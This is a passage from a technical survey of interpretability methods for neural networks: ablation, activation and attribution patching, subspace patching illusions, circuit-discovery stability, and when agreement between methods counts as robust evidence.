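For $h_1$ in the OR network, the denoising estimate is $1 \times 1 = 1$, which is correct. The noising estimate uses the gradient from the clean run and is 0, which is also correct. The approximation fails when a patch crosses the point where the output levels off. Denoising $h_1$ and $h_2$ together has an estimated effect of 2 but a true effect of 1. Noising both has an estimated effect of 0, but the output falls by 1.

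### Compensation after an ablation

In the OR network, $h_2$ compensates for the loss of $h_1$ without changing its own value. In language models, later components also compensate by changing their output when an earlier one is ablated. The ablation then measures the component's contribution minus the rest of the model's compensation.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this by comparing two measures. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the predicted word's logit (its raw score) while everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is the change in that logit when the layer is ablated, including the effect of any resulting changes in later layers. The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation also removes information that later layers use. In a Chinchilla language model with 7 billion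 weights, tested on 1,209 factual prompts, the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers.

Two responses explained the gap. When one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer raised the favored word's score by more than before, and late multilayer perceptrons, which normally lower that score, lowered it by less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

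Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect with single attention heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is $-0.2-(-0.5) = 0.3$. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed some repair, but the amount varied greatly between words. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct word's logit.

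Perhaps 30% of this repair came from rescaling, a step that researchers often treat as a technicality. A language model rescales its activations to a standard size before producing its output. Removing a head's contribution usually makes the activations smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what is left.

A single ablation can be misleading, as the circuit for the Mary sentence shows. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three of the circuit's main name mover heads from GPT-2 Small. The gap between the two names' logits changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Judged by that result alone, the name movers look like a minor part of the circuit. The backups look even less important, since they do little while the name movers are working.

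Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component when researchers measure each component only in the intact model. The OR network is nearly an example. In the clean run, $h_2$ and $h_3$ both have a gradient of 0 and an ablation effect of 0. Once $h_1$ is removed, ablating $h_2$ eliminates the entire output, while ablating $h_3$ still has no effect.

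Their remedy is to ablate each head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and to rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score from the intact model alone was 0.665. To check that the growth wasn't a general reaction to damage, they removed 16 other sets of three heads that disturbed the model about equally, and the score dropped to 0.40. The method requires the researcher to already know which heads to remove first.

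Researchers disagree about whether "backup" is the right description. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. In their account some units always work against a signal, and they work against it less when an ablation removes the signal, much as a counterweight drops when someone cuts the load. To test this they varied the strength of one signal gradually, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through neutral (0) to the value for the opposite answer (−1). The contribution of a later unit $r$ should then follow a straight line,

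$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda ,$$

with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ for a counterweight. A true backup would stay flat until the signal had mostly gone, and rise only then.

In four language models judging statements true or false, 68 of 81 later units had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at other strengths within the same range. In GPT-2 Small's name circuit, seven of the ten testable heads behaved as counterweights. These results are good evidence that a lot of apparent repair is the release of opposition that was already present.

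The counterweight account probably isn't the whole explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads, one at a time, from Pythia-410M, another small language model. Heads that suppress copying became almost inactive, as the account predicts, but the net response of a separate group of backup heads grew. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads reduced suppression but did not produce the backup response. The two responses therefore seem to have different triggers.

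On either account, an ablation can understate what a component does. But Heimersheim and Nanda point out that compensation is usually partial, so an important component's effect tends to remain visible.

### Replacement values the model never normally produces

An ablation is meant to remove the information in an activation, but it does so by substituting another value. Zero has no special meaning for most activations, and a unit that normally varies between 2 and 3 may never come near it. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, replacing a 3 with a 2 reverses the signal ($\lambda = -1$), whereas replacing it with a 0 gives $\lambda = -5$. The resulting change in output may reflect how the model handles an activation far outside its usual range more than what the unit does.

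Rushing and Nanda observed such a case in Pythia-160M. Zeroing the output of one head in the last attention layer could raise the logit of the correct word, even when the head had contributed positively to that logit. No attention head or MLP came after it to compensate, so the increase had to come from the rescaling step.

Averages are less extreme, but they can still be unnatural. The OR network's units are always both on or both off, so the combination (0.5, 0.5) never occurs, yet it happens to produce a full-strength output. Resampled values are ones the model actually produces, but McGrath and colleagues found that the effects of resampling varied a lot between draws, so a reasonably large sample was needed to average out the noise.

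Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend patching from a corrupted prompt because it tends to keep activations closer to normal and lets the researcher control what changes. But patching can still create a state that neither input produces. For example, denoising $h_1$ puts the OR network into the state (1, 0).

Patching also traces only the difference between the two prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that distinguish the two people, but it will miss components that register that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both runs. For the Mary sentence, replacing both mentions of "John" with "Alice" shows where the model represents names, while replacing only the second shows what depends on the repetition. Two patching studies of the same behavior can find different components without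 contradicting each other.

### Errors in the linear estimate

Attribution patching has these problems and others. *AtP* (2024) identifies two reasons why attribution patching can miss important components. Attention may be saturated, so that a small change has no effect although a large one would, as in the clean OR network. Or a component may have large positive and negative effects that nearly cancel, leaving an estimate close to zero that small errors can distort.

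Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive the size of the error. Let $\delta$ be the change in the activation and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Then

$$\text{true effect} = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \text{remainder}.$$

From this they build a warning score, $|\delta^{\top}H\delta|/(2|\hat{\Delta}|)$. A score far below 1 suggests the estimate is sound, but if the score is near 1, curvature could change the estimate's size or even its sign.

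Most of the curvature comes from outside the patched neuron. In three models, the curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times that of the neuron alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so corrections based on the neuron's own activation function fail. Adding $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$ to the estimate works better, especially when the patch is split into several small steps. With five steps, this correction reduced the error by up to 82% in a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

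The derivation assumes that the output changes smoothly, but the OR network's output has a sharp corner, with a second derivative of zero on both sides. Noising $h_1$ and $h_2$ together lowers the output by 1, while the estimate is 0 and the one-step correction adds 0. Using many small steps instead of one would detect the corner.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, October 2026) shows how large the discrepancy can get in robot control. Wulff and Cangelosi examined π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They altered the instructions in five ways, such as swapping a word for a synonym, reversing "left" and "right", or deleting the text. They then estimated each layer's effect with attribution patching and checked a selection of layers with activation patching. Their output measure was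 the error between the model's movement and a demonstrated one.

Attribution patching and activation patching agreed closely for GR00T N1.7, with a Pearson correlation of 0.946 and a rank correlation of 0.972. For π0.5, the correlations were 0.089 and 0.097, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The methods disagreed most on reversed directions, for which attribution patching estimated the largest positive effect of any alteration and activation patching measured a negative effect. In four layers, the estimates were close to zero while the measured effects were strongly negative.

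Wulff and Cangelosi suspect a threshold or saturation that only directional words trigger. That can't be the full explanation, because leaving out the directional cases raised the rank correlation only to 0.251 and barely changed the Pearson correlation. Their paper also describes the direction of the patches inconsistently, once as clean into corrupted and once as the reverse. But a simple sign error is unlikely to be the cause, since it should have spoiled the agreement for GR00T N1.7 as well.

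### Patching one direction within a component

Researchers often want to locate a feature more precisely than a whole layer or head. A feature may correspond to a direction in activation space, a particular weighted combination of many units. Subspace patching replaces only the part of the activation that lies along a chosen direction. For a direction $v$ of length 1, patching from input A into input B gives

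$$h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v .$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can have exactly the intended effect through a route the model does not normally use. Their example is a network with hidden units $a$, $b$ and $c$ that outputs its input $x$. The units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2b + c$. Unit $c$ passes $x$ to the output. Unit $a$ also holds $x$ but does not affect the output. Unit $b$ could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

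Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that mixes $a$ and $b$ equally, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the patch had replaced the signal in $c$. But the patch left $c$ unchanged. It carried part of the difference in $a$, which the network ignores, into $b$, which had been inactive.

The same thing appeared to happen in GPT-2 Small. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as desired. They searched the layer 8 multilayer perceptron, which Wang and colleagues had not found to contribute significantly to the task. Patching along the direction they found reduced the logit gap between the names by 46.7%, while patching the whole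 perceptron widened it by 8%.

At least three quarters of the dimensions in that perceptron cannot affect anything later, because its output matrix discards them. When Makelov and colleagues removed the discarded part of their direction, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The discarded part alone had no effect. They also found a direction in the running activations that all layers add to. This direction removed 140.7% of the gap, reversing the model's preference on average, and still removed 127.5% in the corresponding test.

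Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the diagnostic test would also reject good explanations. In the small network, applying the test to $c$, the unit that really carries the signal, reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so only 20% of the effect remains.

That figure, however, depends on the length of the direction used for patching. Removing the discarded part shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues patched with the shortened version, whereas Makelov and colleagues' formula requires a direction of length 1. After rescaling to that length, the patched output is 5 again and $c$ passes the test. But the misleading mixture of $a$ and $b$ then passes too, because only one combination of units affects this network's output. The small network is therefore a good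 illustration of the illusion, but we can't use it to determine whether the test is sound.

Wu and colleagues also object to measuring a patch by how much of the gap it removes. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half the gap without changing the answer. The patch that removed 46.7% of the gap made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so a component can matter even if it can't reverse the answer by itself.

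The two groups' measurements agree. Wu and colleagues also changed the answer in about 4% of cases when patching at the perceptron and 70% when patching in the running activations. The groups disagree about what a working patch proves. Wu and colleagues think it reveals how the network distributes information, and that "illusion" is the wrong word. Makelov and colleagues want to know which route the model takes when nobody intervenes, and a working patch does not establish that. Claims in circuit research are mostly about that route, so their warning applies whatever the phenomenon is called.

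The most useful warning sign is a direction that has a large effect when the component containing it has none. The result could still be genuine if the component holds two opposing signals that cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their analysis suggests that nearly every perceptron between two communicating components would then have to hold such a pair.

### When the methods should agree

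If a network's output were a weighted sum, $y = \sum_i w_i h_i$, then integrated gradients, ablation, patching in either direction and attribution patching would all give $w_i(h_i - h'_i)$, provided they used the same comparison value $h'_i$. Gradient times input would give the same result when $h'_i = 0$. Real networks are not weighted sums, so researchers should expect the methods to agree only under narrower conditions.

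The methods have to use the same output measure. A logit gap and the share of changed answers can make the same patch look very different, as the 46.7% and 4.2% from GPT-2 Small did. The methods also need the same baseline or replacement value. Zero ablation and noising give $h_1$ the same score partly because its corrupted value happens to be zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that no attribution method avoids such choices and that a score means little unless the researcher reports them.

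The direction of the intervention also has to match, because noising and denoising can validly give opposite results for the same component. An effect of 0 from noising and 1 from denoising indicates redundancy, while 1 from noising and 0 from denoising indicates that several components have to work together. The inputs, including the corrupted ones, must match too, since each choice of prompts traces a different property.

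When all four match, attribution patching and activation patching are meant to measure the same quantity. Any remaining difference is approximation error in attribution patching, so the activation patching result is the one to keep. Integrated gradients average over the whole path between two states, while a patch compares only the endpoints. Even when all four match, integrated gradients and patching should agree only where the output changes at a roughly constant rate along that path and the components do not substitute for or depend on one another.

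## How often do the methods agree on real networks?

Nobody can work out by hand whether those conditions hold in a large language model, but researchers can run two methods on it and compare the results. Published comparisons range from near-perfect agreement to almost none. Some of this variation comes from how researchers score agreement.

### Scores and chance levels

Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings. If two methods' ranks for component $i$ differ by $d_i$, and there are $n$ components,

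$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

A rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs of items that both methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a $\tau$ of 0.5 means that they order 75% of pairs the same way. Pearson correlation uses the scores instead of the ranks, so a few very large scores can dominate it.

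Often only the highest-scoring components matter, and top-$k$ overlap measures the share of one method's top $k$ that are also in the other's. Sign agreement counts a shared component only if both methods also agree on whether it raises or lowers the output. Circuits can differ in size, so researchers usually compare them with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components that appear in both circuits divided by the number that appear in at least one.

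Suppose one method's top three heads are P and Q, which raise the output, and R, which lowers it. Another method's top three are P, R and S, all of which raise it. The overlap is 2/3, the sign agreement is 1/3 because the methods give R opposite signs, and the Jaccard index is 2/4. When two lists of equal size partly overlap, the Jaccard index is always lower than the overlap. If they share half their members, for example, the overlap is 0.5 and the Jaccard index is 0.33.

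Any of these scores means little without the score expected by chance. If someone draws two lists of ten at random from GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, each head on one list has a 10/144 chance of being on the other, so the lists share $10 \times 10/144 = 0.69$ heads on average. Nearly half of such pairs share no heads, and only about 2% share three or more, so even three shared heads out of ten is more overlap than chance usually produces.

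By the same formula, $k^2/n$, the expected chance overlap is large when each list includes most of the items. Two random top-five lists from seven variables share 3.6 on average and can never share fewer than three. Rank correlations also vary more by chance when $n$ is small. For unrelated rankings, they average 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.08 for 144 heads and 0.41 for seven variables.

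Random lists are a weak baseline, however, because two methods may overlap more than chance just by both selecting a few large components that matter for every task. A stricter baseline is the overlap between circuits for *different* tasks.

### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They studied explanations that score a model's inputs, such as words or pixels, rather than its internal components.

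They compared six methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. The other four were the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The four datasets covered criminal defendants (the COMPAS data), loan applicants, news sentences and photographs.

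On the COMPAS data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This disagreement is less concerning because the first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution. The top-five overlaps also need careful interpretation because the data have only seven variables, so two top-five lists chosen at random would overlap by 71% on average.

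Agreement also depended on the unit the methods scored. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored whole regions of the image. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared, and looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

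In a separate online study, 25 people saw pairs of conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input 7%. About a third of their reasons cited a method's theory or publication date, another third cited a match with intuition, and 23% cited the habit of using LIME and SHAP for tabular data. Few of these reasons concern the network being explained, and choosing by intuition favors explanations that seem plausible rather than those that are faithful to the network.

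Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two measured how well each explanation fitted the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses showed arbitrary heuristics or no answer, combines the first two groups, which make up 12 of the 14 people.

### Agreement about internal components

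Attribution patching approximates activation patching, so the two should agree, and they often do. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared them across the 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B. The Pearson correlation was 0.983, and the two top-20 lists shared 19 heads, compared with less than 0.1 expected by chance. The Spearman correlation was only 0.60, probably because most heads have effects so close to zero that small errors change their ranking.

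In Zhang and Wang's experiments, Kendall's $\tau$ between activation patching and attribution patching ranged from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 in Gemma-2-2B, so the two methods ordered between 68% and 86% of pairs the same way. For the Mary task in GPT-2 Small, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest. The one it missed, a layer 4 head that detects repeated names, ranked 7th under activation patching and 27th under attribution patching.

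Agreement can also be high for groups of heads. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) added up attribution scores over 500 sampled sets of heads and compared the totals with the effects of ablating or patching each set. The Pearson correlations were between 0.76 and 0.92. However, errors on individual heads can cancel in a sum, so these correlations are weaker evidence of agreement on any single head.

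Less closely related methods agree much less. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two automated ways of finding circuits. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) is attribution patching with the gradient averaged over a path between the corrupted and clean inputs. RelP (relevance patching) replaces the gradient with a signal that passes the output score back from layer to layer while keeping its total constant. They ran both methods in five language models on 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, including addition, school science questions and the Mary-and-John sentences. An example's circuit was the top 10% of components, and a task's circuit was every component that appeared in the circuits of at least half of its examples.

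The two methods' scores for the same example had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.36. Their circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23 when the components were attention heads and whole perceptrons, and 0.16 when they were single neurons. At the level of heads and perceptrons, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did, since the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

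The high overlap between tasks is itself a problem. EAP-IG's component-level circuits were consistent across examples. In the median case, 88.6% of an example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were multilayer perceptrons. Neurons were more task-specific but less consistent. Ablating a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's did, but only 3.9% of an example's neurons belonged to the task's circuit.

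The online audit of the published Mary circuit found that this comparison was missing. Li and Subramani tested automatically discovered circuits in newer models, so their result does not settle whether the 26 heads in GPT-2 Small are specific to indirect objects, though it makes the question more pressing.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a small neural network probe to predict whether a film review was positive, using 116 sparse autoencoder features from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They explained the probe's predictions with SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient times input that subtracts a baseline. Correlations between the three methods' feature rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. The researchers then increased each feature inside GPT-2 Small and measured the change in the gap between the logits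 for "wonderful" and "awful". The attribution scores had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of these effects, and their correlations with the direction of the effects were not distinguishable from zero.

The comparison is not quite even-handed, because the attributions explain the probe while the interventions test GPT-2 Small, and the two models may use the features differently. The comparison also includes a linear probe as a control. Because this probe's output is a weighted sum, all three attribution methods agree perfectly on it, whatever the language model does.

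Comparing top lists and comparing full rankings can also lead to opposite conclusions about whether methods agree. In *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) trained transformers to predict people's age from 72 blood measurements and other clinical variables, then ranked the variables with three methods. Attention rollout multiplies the attention patterns of successive layers to estimate how much each variable spreads through the network. A gradient method approximates the variables' Shapley values for the prediction. Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks the variables without using the network.

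Biccari and colleagues found that rollout and the gradient scores shared, on average, between 50% and 78% of their top six variables, depending on the network's depth, compared with 8% expected by chance. Yet the Spearman correlation over all 72 variables was close to zero for every pair of methods. These results are compatible because two rankings that share four of their top six variables and are otherwise random have a Spearman correlation of only about 0.15. Whether the methods agree therefore depends on whether the user needs the ranking of the other 66 variables. Biccari and colleagues warn that the overlap is sensitive to the choice of six, and they had one group of patients and three training runs per depth.

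### One method, different examples

If a method gives different results when its data is resampled, it can't be expected to agree reliably with another method. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much EAP-IG's circuits vary in this way, using three tasks in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They made 100 new datasets by bootstrapping, which means drawing examples at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections.

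Some of this instability comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues measured each connection's effect exactly in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. When they approximated the effects with gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Seemingly minor settings mattered even more. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two variants of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 connections for a task about comparing years. The circuits shared only three connections, a Jaccard index of 0.086, yet each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs. The index for the Mary task was similarly low, at 0.071, but it is less informative because neither circuit described the model well. Those circuits had nine and six connections and disagreed with the model on about 69% of inputs.

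A better estimate can remove some of the noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out a flaw in the way EAP-IG averages gradients. Let the input move from corrupted to clean in $K$ steps, with $a^k$ a component's activation and $g^k$ its gradient at step $k$. EAP-IG and their alternative, conductance, give the scores

$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad \text{conductance: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k).$$

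If the activation goes from 0 to 0 to 1 over two steps while the gradient is first 4 and then 1, EAP-IG gives 2.5. Conductance gives 1, because the gradient has no effect in a step where the activation doesn't change. Circuits found with conductance on separate samples of 1,000 sentences overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG circuits did, and often more.

Even with conductance, the circuits found for matching verbs to their subjects in GPT-2 Small varied with the wording of the sentence. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Wu, Tonin and Cevher show the groups in a UMAP plot, but they also compare the circuits directly, so the finding doesn't depend on the plot.

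This seems to conflict with Méloux and colleagues, who found an average Jaccard index of 0.799 when they paraphrased prompts, higher than with bootstrap resampling. But they did not paraphrase the verb task, and they averaged scores over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit. An average over several mechanisms can be stable even if no single sentence uses all of them.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, leave out unstable components. They delete examples at random, run the discovery method on the rest, repeat this 1,000 times, and keep only the components that nearly every run selects. For the Mary task, the resulting circuit needed 12.9% of GPT-2 Small's connections to reach perfect accuracy, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG. The procedure mathematically guarantees that the selected components stay the same when a limited number of examples change. The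 limit is one example at the default settings for images, and larger datasets allow up to 59.

The guarantee covers only stability. On ImageNet photographs, the certified circuits were 95% accurate, compared with 78% for the full network. Anani and colleagues treat this as an improvement, but they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, where a circuit that always named that class would score 100%. A circuit that is much more accurate than the full network also doesn't match the network's behavior well.

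### Working out why two methods disagree

Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles*, an online guide to judging circuit claims, treats disagreement between methods as a finding to report. It lists three possible explanations: one method is flawed, the methods respond to different real properties, or the claim is too vague. Estimation noise is a fourth, and researchers should check for it first because it can look like any of the other three.

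Comparing each method with itself on resampled data shows how much of the disagreement between methods could be noise. If a method's own circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.56, noise is enough to explain an index of 0.5 with another method's circuits. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Noise alone does not explain the disagreement between rollout and gradient rankings in Biccari and colleagues' study. Rollout rankings from separately trained networks had correlations of about 0.65 to 0.80 with one another, and gradient rankings were even more stable. If both methods measured the same thing with that much noise, the correlation between their rankings should be at least about 0.65, but it was near zero.

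If both methods are stable, they may still disagree because they measure different things. To check, researchers can rerun both with the same output measure, replacement values, direction of intervention and inputs. If the methods then agree, the differences in setup caused the disagreement. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports a disagreement worth checking this way in TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Ablating one of its attention heads had the largest effect in layer 0, while patching the same head had the largest effect in layer 6. Two other heads peaked in layers 12 and 13 under both methods. The first head may do something in layer 0 that is necessary for every input, which patching between two inputs would miss. Ablating it with values from the patching experiment's comparison input would test that. Some methods cannot be matched this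 way. Rollout has no output measure, so its ranking can differ from the gradient scores without either being wrong.

A gap that remains after matching may come from a faulty method. When one method approximates another, researchers can compute the exact version for a sample of components, including some that the approximation ranks low. Zhang and Wang's warning score for the layer 4 head that attribution patching missed was 1.32, well above their threshold of 0.3. Their correction moved the head from 27th place to 12th.

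Where no exact version exists, testing a method on a change with a known answer can show what it misses. Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause expressing sentiment to neutral sentences, or deleted the only sentiment word from others, and checked whether attribution ranked the changed features above the unchanged ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 for additions but 0.52 for deletions, so using it to find out what a missing word had contributed would be close to guessing.

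The remaining possibility is that the claim is vague. A researcher can test this by splitting the inputs by wording or subject and looking for circuits in each part. If the methods agree within each part but the parts have different circuits, "the circuit for subject-verb agreement" does not refer to one thing, and the researcher should narrow the claim to particular templates. The researcher should also test each level of description separately and state which one the claim covers, because Li and Subramani's results for heads and neurons supported opposite conclusions about whether circuits are specific to a task.

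Wu, Tonin and Cevher suggest going further and defining a task as the set of inputs that use the same circuit. That would remove the vagueness, but it would also make "this task has a single circuit" true by definition. To make the claim testable, researchers would then have to predict which circuit each new input will use.

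## When is agreement between methods evidence?

Agreement between methods is evidence for a finding only to the extent that the methods would not make the same mistake. Attribution patching and activation patching picked out nearly the same heads for the Mary task, but attribution patching only estimates the results of activation patching, so it tends to repeat activation patching's mistakes. The two results should therefore not be counted as independent evidence for those heads.

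### The argument from coincidence

Scientists call a result robust if they can reach it by several different methods. If several methods support a false finding, they have all gone wrong in the same way. That is unlikely when their errors have unrelated causes, whereas a real effect would make the agreement unsurprising. Agreement between such methods is therefore evidence that the effect is real.

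*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) gives the standard example. The physicist Jean Perrin measured Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, in several very different ways. The philosopher Wesley Salmon later wrote that the agreement between Perrin's results would be a miracle if matter were not made of atoms and molecules.

The modern discussion goes back to *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), by the ecologist Richard Levins. Every manageable model of a population is false in some respect, so a conclusion may come from the simplifications and not from the biology. Levins's remedy was to study the same question with several models that simplify in different ways and to trust the conclusions they share. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. For example, three of his models,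 two that ignored genetics and one that included a gene with two variants, implied that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broader range of conditions. In contrast, two well-known models imply that a high rate of reproduction leads to a smaller average population, but adding extra predation can reverse that result.

*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) extended the idea from models to any means of detecting or measuring something, and described scientists as "triangulating" on a phenomenon. In 1983, the philosopher Ian Hacking applied similar reasoning to microscopes. He argued that if different kinds of microscope show the same structure in a cell, the structure is probably not an artifact, because the instruments rely on "essentially unrelated chunks of physics".

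Interpretability methods are more like microscopes than like Levins's models, since they measure an actual network. But they are less varied than microscopes, and even using different kinds of microscope can mislead. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists believed they had discovered a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with light microscopes and electron microscopes, after preserving the cells in several ways, and apparently even in living cells. Biochemists purified mesosomes and tried to work out their function. Most biologists now think mesosomes are artifacts, partly because of what they saw after adopting new ways of preserving the cells. Stegenga and Menon use the term pseudorobustness for such cases, where the methods agree but share a source of error.

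### Different things must look different

Researchers need to show that their methods agree and that each method gives different results for different things. Otherwise, the methods might agree only because none of them responds to what it is supposed to measure, like two thermometers stuck at 20 degrees.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske built this requirement into a table of correlations called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Suppose researchers measure people's sociability and diligence using both a questionnaire and ratings from friends. The questionnaire's sociability scores should correlate strongly with the friends' ratings of sociability, which Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity. They should correlate less with the friends' ratings of diligence and with the questionnaire's diligence scores, which is called discriminant validity. If the two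 questionnaire scores correlate most strongly with each other, they may mainly reflect how people fill in questionnaires.

Mechanistic Validity applies the matrix to circuits, with tasks in place of personality traits. If $r$ measures the agreement between two results, methods $a$ and $b$ should agree more about task $i$ than they do across two different tasks $i$ and $j$:

$$r_{ia,\,ib} > r_{ia,\,jb} \quad \text{for } i \neq j .$$

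The circuits that two methods find for the same task should also be more alike than the circuits that one method finds for different tasks. Li and Subramani's circuits of attention heads and multilayer perceptrons fail this test, because changing the method altered them more than changing the task did.

The matrix also assumes that researchers can separate what they are studying from the tool they are using. Wimsatt suspected that failure to do this was a severe problem in the personality studies that Campbell and Fiske had reviewed, and Fiske agreed. The same problem can arise for circuits if "the circuit for the Mary task" just means the set of heads that activation patching selects, because then no other method can confirm or contradict it.

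### How much a second result adds

Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 findings that researchers test are true, and that each method supports 80% of true findings and 20% of false ones. One method then supports 160 true findings and 160 false ones, so a finding it supports has a 50% chance of being true. If a second method makes its errors independently of the first, both methods support 128 of the true findings and 32 of the false ones, and the chance rises to 80% for a finding that both support. When the second method contradicts the first, the chance falls to 20%, the same as before either method was used.

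The same calculation can be written with odds. Let $H$ be the claim that the finding is true, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ the two positive results:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\neg H\mid E_1,E_2)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\cdot\frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1\mid \neg H)}\cdot\frac{P(E_2\mid H)}{P(E_2\mid \neg H)} .$$

The odds start at 1 to 4, and each of the two results multiplies them by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which gives 4 to 1. Multiplying is valid only if the methods are independent in the sense that, once we know whether the finding is true, learning one method's result doesn't help us predict the other's. Stegenga and Menon distinguish this from the independence Hacking had in mind, where methods rely on different materials or theories. Methods can work differently and still tend to fail on the same cases. Conversely, a shared assumption does little harm if it is well established, as wave optics is for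 microscopes.

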